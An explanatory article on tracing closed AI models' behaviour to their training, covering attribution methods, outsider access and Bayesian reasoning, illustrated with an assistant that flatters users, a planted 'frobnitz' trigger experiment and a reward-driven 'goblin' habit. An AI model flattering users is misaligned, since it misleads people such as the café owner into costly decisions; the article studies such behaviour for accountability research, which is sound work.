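# Tracing the behaviour of closed AI models to their training: what outsiders can learn and what disclosure would add

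## What does it mean to trace a model's behaviour to its training?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on an enormous quantity of example text rather than by hand. When an assistant built on such a model flatters people, refuses harmless requests or changes its tone from one month to the next, the cause may lie anywhere in the training process or in the software the developer has put around the model. Tracing the behaviour to its training means finding which part of the training caused it.

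ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on closed-weight models, which means that the developer keeps the parameters and others use the model through an app or an API (the interface through which other software sends it requests). Only the developer can look directly for the causes of these assistants' behaviour. Outsiders (researchers, auditors, journalists and users with no privileged access to the developer's records or systems) can see what an assistant does but usually cannot establish why.

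Suppose a company replaces the model behind its popular assistant with an updated version. Before the update, when a café owner asked about opening a second branch while her first was losing money, the assistant asked about the losses. After the update, it calls the plan bold and praises her instinct for business. Other users report the same kind of change. In its release note, the company mentions only "a warmer personality". (OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after similar complaints.) What made the assistant flatter people?

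### How an assistant is made

Training begins with pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. A pretrained model can continue a document, but it is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. It has also learned from the great deal of human flattery in that text.

Post-training covers everything the developer does to the model after that. In instruction tuning, the developer trains it on requests paired with good answers. If many of those answers open with a compliment, the model will tend to do the same. In preference training, people (or another model) rank two or more answers to the same request, and the training makes the model more likely to give answers like the higher-ranked ones. If raters favour flattering answers, the model can end up flattering users even if nobody wrote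 a flattering example.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common form of preference training, is one use of reinforcement learning. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes the process: the model generates several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores each one, and training then updates the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward might come from whether code passes its tests, from another model's rating or from users' thumbs-up clicks. This matters for tracing a behaviour because the model generates the answers it learns from. A complete list of the texts the developer collected would omit those answers and the scoring rule.

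The finished model runs inside a deployment layer. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. Memory adds notes from earlier conversations. Retrieval fetches documents when the user asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Routing decides which of several models answers; for example, OpenAI sends requests for "gpt-5.6" to the model gpt-5.6-sol. Each of these can change behaviour without changing any parameters. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, can be more sensitive to instructions in files it can access, and strongly recommends that they audit those files.

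### What an attribution claims

To attribute a behaviour to some data or to a step in training is to make the counterfactual claim that the behaviour would be weaker or absent if the developer had left out that data or step and kept everything else the same. Training data attribution is the field that tries to estimate such differences for data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's usual output as a score for each training example, showing how much that example contributed to the model's prediction on a given input.

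Leaving data out of training can mean removing it or replacing it. Suppose the company had trained the updated assistant on ratings from ordinary users. Dropping those ratings and swapping them for ratings from professional reviewers are different experiments that might well give different results, so an attribution should specify which comparison it relies on. The effect will usually be a matter of degree, such as flattery in 45 replies out of a hundred instead of 60. If the user ratings and the instruction-tuning answers would each have been enough to make the assistant flatter people, though, removing either changes almost nothing, and a test that removes one thing at a time will wrongly suggest that neither contributes.

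Measuring a behaviour is different from tracing it to training. An outsider can send a thousand doubtful business plans to the old and new versions of an assistant and count the compliments in the replies. The count can establish that the assistant changed and by how much, but not whether the cause was a new system prompt or new ratings used in training.

Showing that a text was in the training set is also not enough to trace a behaviour to it. A collection of wedding speeches might be in the pretraining data and have no effect on how the assistant talks about cafés. Zhang and colleagues treat testing for a text's presence, called membership inference, as a separate task from attribution. Attribution, as they define it, starts from the list of training examples, so an outsider without the list has nothing to score. They consider missing data a more severe problem for attribution than missing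 details of the model, and they assume throughout their study that the outsider has the full dataset.

Explaining a behaviour's internal mechanism also doesn't show which part of training produced it. A researcher with the weights might find a pattern of activity that grows stronger when the model flatters, and might reduce the flattery by suppressing that pattern. This would explain how the model produces a compliment, but not whether the ratings or the example answers had put the pattern there. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction when it lists the access each audit technique needs: weights are enough to study a model's mechanisms, but an auditor needs separate access to the training data to evaluate it.

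### Four levels at which to name a cause

People who ask for "the cause" of a behaviour may mean different things by it, and evidence that satisfies one of them can be useless to another.

| Level | Candidate in the invented case | What would count as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single example | One rated conversation in which the winning reply gushes over a business plan | A ranking of training examples by their influence on the reply to the café owner, plus a check that retraining without the top ones makes the reply cooler |
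| Dataset | A batch of thumbs-up ratings from users | The rate of flattery after training without the batch, or with another in its place, set beside the rate in the released model |
| Training stage | Preference training | Rates of flattery just before and just after the stage, or, better, a second training run that skips or alters it |
| Deployment layer | A new line in the system prompt that asks for warmth | Rates of flattery from the same model with and without the line |

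Removing one training example from millions will seldom change anything a user could see, so it is more useful to identify a group of influential examples.

Comparing the model before and after a stage can miss a cause from an earlier stage. Flattery may first appear after preference training because that stage brought out a tendency the model had picked up in pretraining, in which case both stages pass the counterfactual test. A stage can also cause a behaviour through a setting rather than its data. The same thumbs-up ratings might have done no harm with a smaller weight in the reward, and then no document in the dataset would reveal the fault.

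The deployment layer involves no training, but it belongs on the list because an investigator has to rule it out first. If deleting a line from the system prompt makes the flattery disappear, there is no need to search the ratings for a cause. Even this check is awkward from outside because, as Casper and colleagues point out, someone who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot study the model separately from the filters the developer applies to those inputs and outputs.

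### Who wants the answer

Safety researchers want to know which training practices make models flatter users, so that developers can avoid them. For this purpose, identifying the dataset or training stage responsible is often enough. Regulators want similar information, but they also want to know who is responsible. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can see a developer's data and methods can trace problems to particular datasets and decisions, which gives the developer a reason to take more care over them.

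If the café owner borrowed money for the second branch, she has a narrower interest in whether the company knew, or chose, that its assistant would talk this way. Casper and colleagues note that people in the European Union harmed by automated decisions may have a right to an explanation, and that the explanation may entitle them to a remedy. It is doubtful that bad advice from a chatbot would count as such a decision. But if someone does owe her an explanation, it has to be accurate as well as plausible. Casper and colleagues cite the US standards institute NIST, which asks that an explanation correctly reflect the reason for the output.

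Authors, publishers and other suppliers of data want to know how much their material contributed to what a model can do, because payment could depend on it. They may not care about flattery at all. Zhang and colleagues' typical outside investigator is a data provider who wants to rank a contribution against the rest of the training set. That requires answers at the finest level, for particular works or collections.

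### What access outsiders have

Casper and colleagues sort access into four kinds. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and the ability to train it further. "Outside-the-box" access, a term they coined, covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including data, code, documentation and internal test results. For attribution, it helps to divide these slightly more finely and to check each against what developers offered customers in late 2026.

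Anyone who pays can query a closed model, but this access has limits. Anthropic acknowledges that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at the setting meant to remove randomness. An outsider therefore has to ask each question many times. Access to a particular version also expires. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5, released in August 2025, to shut down on 11 December 2026.

Output probabilities show how likely the model was to choose each word or word fragment, so they can reveal a drift towards praise before it is common enough to notice in the replies. Developers have been withdrawing them. OpenAI does not return them when a GPT-6 model uses its reasoning mode, which customers can switch off in the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's interface for software built for OpenAI's models silently ignores most unsupported fields, according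 to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, and the Chinese edition, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the request for probabilities among the ignored fields. The evidence for Google is thinner and comes from customers on its developer forum. One thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reproduces an error message from spring 2026 saying that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support the feature. By late August, J_Kvt was getting probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, according to the thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*.

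Fine-tuning through an API lets an outsider train the developer's own model further, on data of the outsider's choosing, without ever holding the weights. Here the developers differ:

- OpenAI is closing its self-serve service. It shut out organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 means 14 January 2027. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for the flagship, has "Not supported" beside fine-tuning.
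- Anthropic does not currently offer fine-tuning through the Claude API and refers interested customers to their contact at the company. In June 2026 AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed one Claude model that customers of Amazon's cloud could tune, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024.
- Google still sells it for recent models. Customers can tune Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by reinforcement learning, with prompts and a reward function of their own. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* also describes training on example answers, and recommends at least 100 to 500 of them.

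Closed-weight developers withhold their models' weights, which also prevents outsiders from computing the gradients that many attribution methods use. A gradient shows how small changes to the model's parameters would affect its error on a given example. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, under which an auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its parameters. The commercial services described above give much less access than that.

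Checkpoints, the copies of a model's parameters that a developer saves during training, would let an outsider see at what stage the flattery appeared. Google gives checkpoints to its fine-tuning customers, but these come from the customer's own tuning run and don't show how Google trained Gemini.

Training data and code are the hardest for outsiders to get. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as undisclosed. Anthropic did describe the data in general terms, as public and proprietary material that included text from public websites and text generated by other models. An outsider would need the training examples themselves to score them.

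## What do attribution methods need from inside the developer?

According to Zhang and colleagues, attribution needs five things: the list of training examples, the model's configuration, the training algorithm, the trained model and enough computing power. The established methods rely on these to different degrees, and those that use less computing power are generally less accurate.

Every method starts by turning the behaviour into a number. For a language model this is usually the loss, which is lower for text to which the model assigns a higher probability. In the café case, an investigator could measure the updated model's loss on the assistant's gushing reply about the second branch. That reply is then the query, and the method scores each training example by how much it raised or lowered the loss on the query.

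### Retraining without some of the data

The most direct method, leave-one-out, deletes one example from the training set, trains the model again and compares the loss on the query. Write $S$ for the training set, $z$ for the example, $q$ for the query, $L$ for the loss and $\theta(S)$ for the parameters that come from training on $S$. The score is

$$\text{LOO}(z,q) = L(q,\theta(S \setminus z)) - L(q,\theta(S))$$

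A positive score means the gushing reply became less likely when the model was trained without the example. This experiment tests attribution's counterfactual claim, but testing ten million examples would take ten million training runs. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) that leave-one-out also misses the influence of near-identical examples, because it removes only one at a time.

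The method in *Datamodels* (2022) removes data in bulk. A researcher draws many random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, trains a model on each and records its output on the query, $f(q;\theta(S_j))$. A regression then finds one score for each training example, so that adding up the scores of the examples in a subset predicts the output:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\beta^{\top}\mathbf{1}_{S_j} - f(q;\theta(S_j))\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

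Here $\beta$ is the list of scores, $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ is a row of ones and zeros marking which examples are in the subset, and the last term pushes most of the scores to zero. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, the predictions matched the real outputs almost perfectly. But *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) says that accurate scores may require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models.

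Both methods need the full dataset and recipe, and enough computing power to repeat the developer's work many times. Neither uses gradients or the internals of the released model.

### A test for the cheaper methods

Nobody could afford this for a large language model, but the same experiment on a small model can check how well a cheaper method works. Park and colleagues call the result the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, a researcher

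1. draws random subsets of the training set, trains a model on each and records the output on the query;
2. adds up, for each subset, the scores that the cheaper method gave to the examples in it, and treats the total as that method's prediction;
3. calculates the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs, which measures how closely the two put the subsets in the same order.

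A score of 1 means the predicted order matches the actual order perfectly, and a score near 0 means the predictions are useless. Researchers usually average the score over many queries.

The test has two weaknesses. Because it compares only the order, a method can do well while badly misjudging the size of an effect. It also removes data at random, whereas an investigator usually wants to know the effect of removing something specific, such as a batch of user ratings. A high score is good evidence, but not proof, that a method would identify that effect.

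### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided retraining with a technique from statistics. Instead of deleting an example, they asked what would happen if it counted very slightly more in training. Calculus gives the answer from the finished model:

$$I(z,q) = -\nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the training gradient, $\nabla L(z,\theta)$, which shows which way the example pushes the parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions where moving the parameters would sharply raise that loss and enlarges it where the loss would barely change. The query gradient, $\nabla L(q,\theta)$, then shows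 whether the resulting movement makes the gushing reply more or less likely. A negative result means that giving the example more weight would make the reply more likely. Multiplying the result by $-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, estimates the effect of deleting the example.

An investigator needs the final weights and the whole training set, since the Hessian depends on every example. For a model with two billion parameters, the Hessian would have four quintillion entries, so practical versions of the method estimate its effect on one gradient at a time instead of writing it out.

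Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched real leave-one-out retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The derivation assumes that training found the single best set of parameters and that the loss is bowl-shaped around it, but neither is true of a large neural network. Park and colleagues found that influence functions had much lower linear datamodeling scores than their own method on neural networks for images and text.

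### TracIn

Influence functions use only the finished model, whereas TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced, uses the training run. In the method's ideal form, a training example's score is the total fall in the query's loss across the steps that use that example. If each step uses only one example, the scores of all the examples add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over the whole run.

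Doing this at every step would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_i)$$

At each checkpoint $\theta_i$, the investigator multiplies the example's gradient by the query's gradient entry by entry, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by the learning rate $\eta_i$, which sets the size of the training steps at that point. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the example also made the query more likely.

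Take a model with only two parameters, two checkpoints and a learning rate of 0.1.

| | Query gradient | Gradient of example A | A × query | Gradient of example B | B × query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | 2 | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Checkpoint 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 2) | 2 |

Example A scores 0.1 × (2 + 0) = 0.2 and example B scores 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4. With only the last checkpoint, A scores 0 and B scores 0.2, although A did half as much as B to make the query more likely. A scores 0 because the model had already learned what it could from A by the time the developer saved that checkpoint.

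The same thing happens in real models. Pruthi and colleagues mislabelled a tenth of the pictures in CIFAR-10 and used TracIn to look for them. It found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint, and more of the trucks with a later one. In a second experiment, with handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training gave scores closer to those of the step-by-step calculation than the final checkpoint did. Late in training, the loss flattens and the gradients become small. Even with several checkpoints, TracIn skips the training steps between them, which may make its estimates less accurate, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research.

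TracIn can also score a whole dataset, which suits a suspect batch of ratings better than scoring one conversation at a time. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) gives the formula, which adds up the scores over every example in the dataset and every query. It also relays a warning that unusual examples can have very large gradients and so look more influential than they are.

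TracIn estimates how much an example contributed to the training run that took place, whereas leave-one-out measures how the model would differ if it had been trained without that example. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the parameters over time. The two results can differ because the model might have learned the same thing from other examples if the developer had left that one out.

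### TRAK

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to get close to the accuracy of datamodels with far less training. It has five steps:

1. Replace the neural network with a linear approximation around its final parameters. The inputs to this simpler model are the network's gradients.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it drastically while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are.
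3. Apply a standard influence formula for simple classifiers to the shortened gradients.
4. Repeat for several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and average the results.
5. Set the smallest scores to zero.

For a single model, step 3 gives

$$\tau(q) = \phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q$$

where $\phi(q)$ is the query's shortened gradient, $\Phi$ stacks up the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and $Q$ gives more weight to examples the model still gets wrong. The inverse in the middle does the job of the inverse Hessian, but on a much smaller table.

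In tests, TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels and used less than a hundredth of the computing on average. It still requires several trained models. A developer that has kept checkpoints from one training run can use those instead of training separate models, which saves most of the computing.

| Method | Training data | Weights | Checkpoints | Gradients | Training settings | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
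| Leave-one-out | All | Final model, for comparison | No | No | All | One training run per example |
| Datamodels | All | Not those of the released model | No | No | All | Tens to hundreds of thousands of training runs |
| Influence functions | All | Final model | No | Query and training examples, plus an estimate of the Hessian | The loss function | No retraining, but heavy for large models |
| TracIn | All | Included in the checkpoints | Several, from across the run | Query and training examples, at each checkpoint | Learning rates | One pass over the data per checkpoint |
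| TRAK | All | Several models | Can replace the separate models | Query and training examples, for each model | Needed to train the extra models | A handful of training runs |

Someone who pays to query a closed model gets none of this and must also supply the computing power. Zhang and colleagues try to replace some of what is missing with stand-in models.

### How accurate the methods are with full access

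Until recently, even an investigator with everything listed in the table could get poor answers about a neural network. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) largely fixed this for small models by computing the influence function exactly instead of approximating it.

Their method treats the whole training run as one long calculation and works backwards through it. At each step, it loads the parameters, the optimizer's running averages and the batch of training examples. It calculates how much each example's weight in that step affected the query, then carries the sensitivity back to the previous step. Adding up an example's contributions across all steps gives its influence. The investigator needs the training data, its order, the starting parameters and every setting.

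Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. Earlier methods estimate how a new model would turn out on average if the developer trained it on different data. Ilyas and Engstrom hold the random choices fixed, so they can ask how one particular model would have turned out on different data, which is what an investigator wants to know about a released assistant. Zhang and colleagues note that the linear datamodeling score cannot evaluate attribution for a specific checkpoint. MAGIC avoids this limitation because the retrained models share the original's random choices.

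The drawback is that each query takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to spread this computation over many queries by running the backward pass on carefully chosen mixtures of queries and using the results to estimate the influences for each one. The table gives linear datamodeling scores for removing a random 1% of the training data. SPELL is the version of their method they designed for this test.

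| Method | Model | Data under study | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom) | ResNet-9, an image classifier | 50,000 pictures | 0.96 |
| MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom) | Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters | About 300,000 instruction-tuning examples | 0.97 |
| MAGIC (Chen and colleagues) | ResNet-9, 10 million parameters | 50,000 pictures | 0.91 |
| MAGIC (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-2-style language model, 92 million parameters | 2,048 passages from children's stories | 0.995 |
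| SPELL, 100 passes for 500 queries | The same ResNet-9 | 50,000 pictures | 0.45 |
| SPELL, 100 passes for 500 queries | The same GPT-2-style model | 2,048 passages from children's stories | 0.55 |

In Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, existing methods scored about 0.25 on ResNet-9 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. Calculating influence exactly is therefore an advance, and estimating it with less compute loses roughly half the accuracy.

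The high scores come with conditions. For both language models in the table, the researchers started from a pretrained model and attributed only what happened during fine-tuning. With Gemma-2B, they trained only a small set of added parameters. MAGIC's predictions also get worse as more data is removed. In Chen and colleagues' image test, its score fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the pictures instead of 1%. An investigator may suspect an entire dataset, and removing it could be a much larger change than any of these. The method also requires a training process in which small changes to the data produce small, regular changes in the model. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training routines need some adjustment to behave this way.

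Attributing a model's general tendency to flatter might take less compute than the figures for separate queries suggest. Chen and colleagues show that one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of queries. A developer could therefore add up the losses on a thousand flattering replies and find which training examples lowered the total, using only the compute needed for one query. The developer would not get a separate explanation for each reply, but might not need one.

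In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) make two copies of a trained model and train each for ten more steps on the text they want to explain, raising the text's probability in one copy and lowering it in the other. They then measure the loss of every training example under both copies. The examples whose loss differs most get the highest scores, on the hypothesis that if training on the text strongly changes the loss on an example, training on that example also affected the text.

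They tested this on two GPT-2-style models they had trained from scratch, one on 230 million tokens (words or parts of words) of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of old books. Their main measure, the tail-patch score, is the percentage change in the text's probability after the finished model is trained for one more step on the highest-ranked examples. Using the top 20 examples changed the probability by 77% for the Wikipedia model, compared with 9% for random examples. For the book model, the change was 471%, compared with 43%.

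Ordinary keyword search, which uses the training data but no model, reached 68% on Wikipedia. With only the top example, it beat the new method, 159% to 134%. On the books, where the aim was to trace style, keyword search reached only 104% with the top 20. Flattery is closer to a style than to a fact, so searching the training data for words from the gushing reply would probably not find the cause of the flattery.

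These percentages are not comparable with linear datamodeling scores. The tail-patch score also favours the method somewhat, because both the score and the method depend on how a finished model reacts to a little extra training. Retraining is a better check. For four generated passages, Berdoz and colleagues removed the method's top 20, 50 and 100 examples and retrained the model. The loss on the passages rose more than when they removed examples picked by rival methods. This result is encouraging, but it covers only four passages.

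These tests are far from frontier scale. The largest model has about 2 billion parameters, and the largest pretraining set has 230 million tokens. Berdoz and colleagues call their own method impractical for commercial models, which they say learn from hundreds of billions of tokens, about a thousand times as many. Computing exact influence for a single query would cost a developer several times as much as the original training run. It could be affordable for a short fine-tuning stage, so a developer that suspects one such stage could start there, but it would have to assume that the cause is in that stage and not in pretraining.

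### Why reinforcement learning is harder

The methods above work on a stored collection of examples. In pretraining and instruction tuning, this collection exists before training begins, but in reinforcement learning the model writes the answers it learns from, called rollouts, as it trains.

Suppose the café assistant's developer used a reward function that slightly favoured warm replies. In the first round, a few replies happen to be warmer than the rest and score higher. Training makes warmth more likely, so the next round contains more of it. After many rounds the logs are full of gushing replies, and a method that ranks rollouts might put some of them at the top. That ranking would be accurate in a sense, but the model wrote those replies because of the reward function, which is not an example in any dataset.

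If the reward comes from a second model trained on people's ratings, the cause can be another step back, in those ratings. The assistant may never see them, because it learns from the scores the reward model gives its answers. The cause could also be in the task environment, for instance if the test that marks an answer as correct has a loophole.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define leave-one-out for this setting. They remove one use of a rollout, replay the rest of the training with whatever new text the altered model would have produced, and compare the final models. The rollout can matter in two ways. It changes the parameters directly, and the changed parameters then alter what the model writes in later rounds. Liu and colleagues track the resulting difference in the parameters, $\Delta$, with a formula that has one term for each:

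$$\Delta_t^{(j)} = A_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(j-1)} + B_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(0)}$$

Here $t$ is a later round and $j$ is a training step within it. The first term carries the difference forward from the previous step. The second accounts for the new text, which depends on how different the model already was when the round began.

A rollout's effect can change sign over time. In a simulated spacecraft landing, Liu and colleagues found samples that looked harmful in the short run but helped in the long run. A method that scores each round separately would misjudge these samples.

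Their own estimates are better than TracIn's but still weak. On two standard simulations of walking and running robots, their method had linear datamodeling scores of 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Leaving out the term for newly written text made almost no difference. Omitting it would simplify the calculation, but the test covered only two rounds of training. Their theory predicts that the term's relative importance grows slowly over more rounds if the learning rate falls in a particular way. The result may therefore not hold for a language model that has spent thousands of rounds learning from its own answers.

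Some researchers use influence scores to improve reinforcement learning instead of explaining its results. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) scores each rollout in a language model's post-training and filters out those that seem unhelpful. Liu and colleagues use a similar method and report better results when training a language model to be less toxic. This shows that the scores contain useful information, but a filter can improve training without identifying the cause of any particular behaviour.

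*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports the most direct test for a language model. Nautiyal, an independent researcher, planted a behaviour with a known cause in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. A little supervised training taught the model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Reinforcement learning then strengthened this response by giving a bonus to some of the early rollouts that contained "QZXBT". Nautiyal tested whether attribution methods could find the rollouts that had received the bonus.

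The gradient methods seemed to work at first. About 40% of the rollouts they ranked highest were the right ones, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three training runs. The bonus had made the rewards in the early rounds more varied, which produced larger updates, so the methods had mostly found the steps in which the model was learning anything at all.

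Nautiyal then looked at individual answers to the same prompt and corrected for how fluent they were. A version of TracIn scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a fresh set of answers from the second model, the score dropped from 0.62 to 0.53. But the gradient of the nonsense word alone pointed in the expected direction in all three runs, which suggests that scoring parts of answers might work better than scoring whole ones.

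Retraining did find the cause. In earlier runs with a closely matched setup, removing the rollouts that had received the bonus lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing. These results come from one small model and one artificial habit, but the gradient methods' failure is still worrying because Nautiyal had deliberately made the cause easy to find.

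Flattery is likely to be harder to trace. Nautiyal cites 2026 work on preference training in which Blank and colleagues found that the cause of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was spread across the whole set of preference data. They could not use their attribution method to filter it out without removing much of the data. If the café assistant's flattery has a similar cause, there may be no short list of responsible examples, and an investigator would do better to compare whole datasets or reward functions.

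The most reliable way to test a reward function is to change it and train again. A method that takes less compute may be possible in principle. Ilyas and Engstrom's exact method belongs to a family that can measure how sensitive a model is to choices made before training, such as the weight of one part of a reward. However, their experiments cover only the weights of training examples.

To trace a behaviour to reinforcement learning, an investigator needs the tasks, every version of the reward function the developer used, and the rollouts with their scores. Developers may not have kept all of these. Nautiyal's training logs stored only short codes computed from each rollout, not the text, so the tests on individual answers had to use new answers from a saved checkpoint.

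## Why do a model's outputs not reveal their own cause?

An outsider who has none of these records can still collect as many of the model's replies as the budget allows. The argument that this will not reveal the cause of a behaviour has two premises:

1. Different training histories can produce models that give the same outputs on every prompt the outsider tests.
2. If a piece of evidence is equally likely under two causes, it gives no reason to prefer either of them.

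Queries alone therefore cannot distinguish between two such causes. The premise about training histories is easier to dispute than the premise about evidence, because it is a claim about real models, while the premise about evidence follows from the rules of probability.

### Would enough prompts tell the histories apart?

Taken literally, that claim is probably false for most pairs of training histories. Two training runs that differ by one batch of ratings will end with slightly different parameters, and some prompt will probably expose the difference. An outsider who asks enough varied questions should eventually find one that does.

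The best evidence for this reply comes from *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), which identified models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer to up to 96 such requests, then matched new answers from an unnamed model to the model most likely to have produced them. With one answer to each of 40 requests, this method picked the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. Most models give similar answers, but each repeats a few unusual ones, such as "petrichor" where the others tend to answer "lavender".

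However, the method worked only because Parikh already had a profile of every candidate. To use it on the café assistant, an outsider would need one copy of the model trained with the suspect ratings and another trained without them. Without those copies, the outsider could find many quirks in the updated assistant and still not know which training history produced them.

In one of Parikh's cases, the company Writer has not named a base model for its Palmyra X5. Palmyra's answers are closest to those of Qwen3 235B, an open model, and Qwen's are closest to Palmyra's. Parikh concludes that the two models answer alike, but not that Writer built Palmyra from Qwen. Whether it did is a much simpler question about a model's history than which ratings made the model flatter people. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a method for answering it, REEF, which compares the two models' internal activity,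 but a closed model's API does not expose this activity.

A description of the training data would not be enough to predict a model's outputs either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on the rest of the training process. The two training histories may well produce different outputs, but the argument still holds because the outsider doesn't know which outputs each would produce.

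### The flattering assistant in numbers

Suppose an outsider considers three possible causes of the café assistant's flattery and, before running any tests, gives them these probabilities: a reward for user approval (50%), a set of flattering instruction-tuning answers (30%) and a system prompt that asks for warmth (20%). The numbers are invented, and for now they assume that exactly one of the causes is at work. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each cause $C_i$ after seeing evidence $E$:

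$$P(C_i \mid E) = \frac{P(C_i)\,P(E \mid C_i)}{\sum_j P(C_j)\,P(E \mid C_j)}$$

The outsider starts by describing doubtful business plans to the assistant in its app, and the assistant praises them. If the probability of this praise is 0.9 under each of the three causes, the rule multiplies all three starting probabilities by 0.9 and then rescales them to add up to 100%, which returns them to 50%, 30% and 20%. Another thousand plans would make the outsider more certain that the assistant flatters people, but would not help identify the cause.

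The outsider then sends the same plans through the API without a system prompt, and the flattery persists. A tendency that training put into the parameters should remain without the prompt, so the likelihood of this result is 0.9 under each of the two training causes. If the app's system prompt were the cause, the flattery should have disappeared, so the likelihood under that cause is 0.05.

| Cause | Before the test | Likelihood of the result | Product | After the test |
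|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for user approval | 50% | 0.9 | 0.45 | 62% |
| Flattering instruction set | 30% | 0.9 | 0.27 | 37% |
| System prompt | 20% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1% |

The test has nearly excluded the system prompt. It worked because the outsider could remove the suspected cause and knew roughly what should happen. But the reward is still favoured over the instruction set by 5 to 3, as it was before the test.

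A more specific observation might change that ratio. Suppose the assistant keeps using the phrase "bold vision", and the outsider judges this to be four times as likely if the model learned from example answers as if it learned from a reward. The odds now favour the instruction set by 12 to 5, but that result depends on the factor of four, which is a guess.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that later models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures even more often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward, although the outputs could easily have misled an outsider into guessing that the models had copied the word from examples.

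The first clue was that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. An outsider could have noticed the difference by switching personalities, and might have blamed the Nerdy system prompt. But goblins also turned up without that prompt. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks from its reinforcement learning runs and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for a nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with creature words. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI also found many goblins in the examples used for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5.

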